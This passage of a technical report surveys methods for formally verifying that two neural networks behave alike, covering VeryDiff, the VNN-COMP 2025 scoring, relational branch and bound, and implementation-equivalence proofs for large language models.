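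This approach suits comparing an agent before and after a small update. It is less useful for two agents trained from different random seeds, as in the Cartpole experiment, because their weights may have little in common even if they behave alike. Teuber and colleagues expect the speed advantage to shrink as the weights diverge, and *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) likewise notes that the tighter limits depend on the networks having the same architecture and similar weights. VeryDiff's method didn't help to prove that two networks always choose the same option, but it did help to prove a weaker guarantee, that they choose the same option whenever the old network is sufficiently confident.

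Progress on larger networks has been limited. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still describe verifying even a single network as an open problem. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. A developer can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample provided, but has to trust the verifier for an UNSAT answer, which means that no counterexample exists. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call proofs that relate several network outputs "much underexplored". They tested their method on collision avoidance networks and image classifiers, but compared one network's outputs on two similar inputs rather than the outputs of two networks.

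Proofs about much larger models exist, but they address an easier problem. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether two programs implement the same language model correctly. The proof took 350 seconds for a model with 12 billion parameters. Both programs are meant to perform the same calculation, so the proof can match them part by part. The parts of two separately trained policies don't correspond in this way, and developers comparing policies of that size still have to rely on sampling and search.
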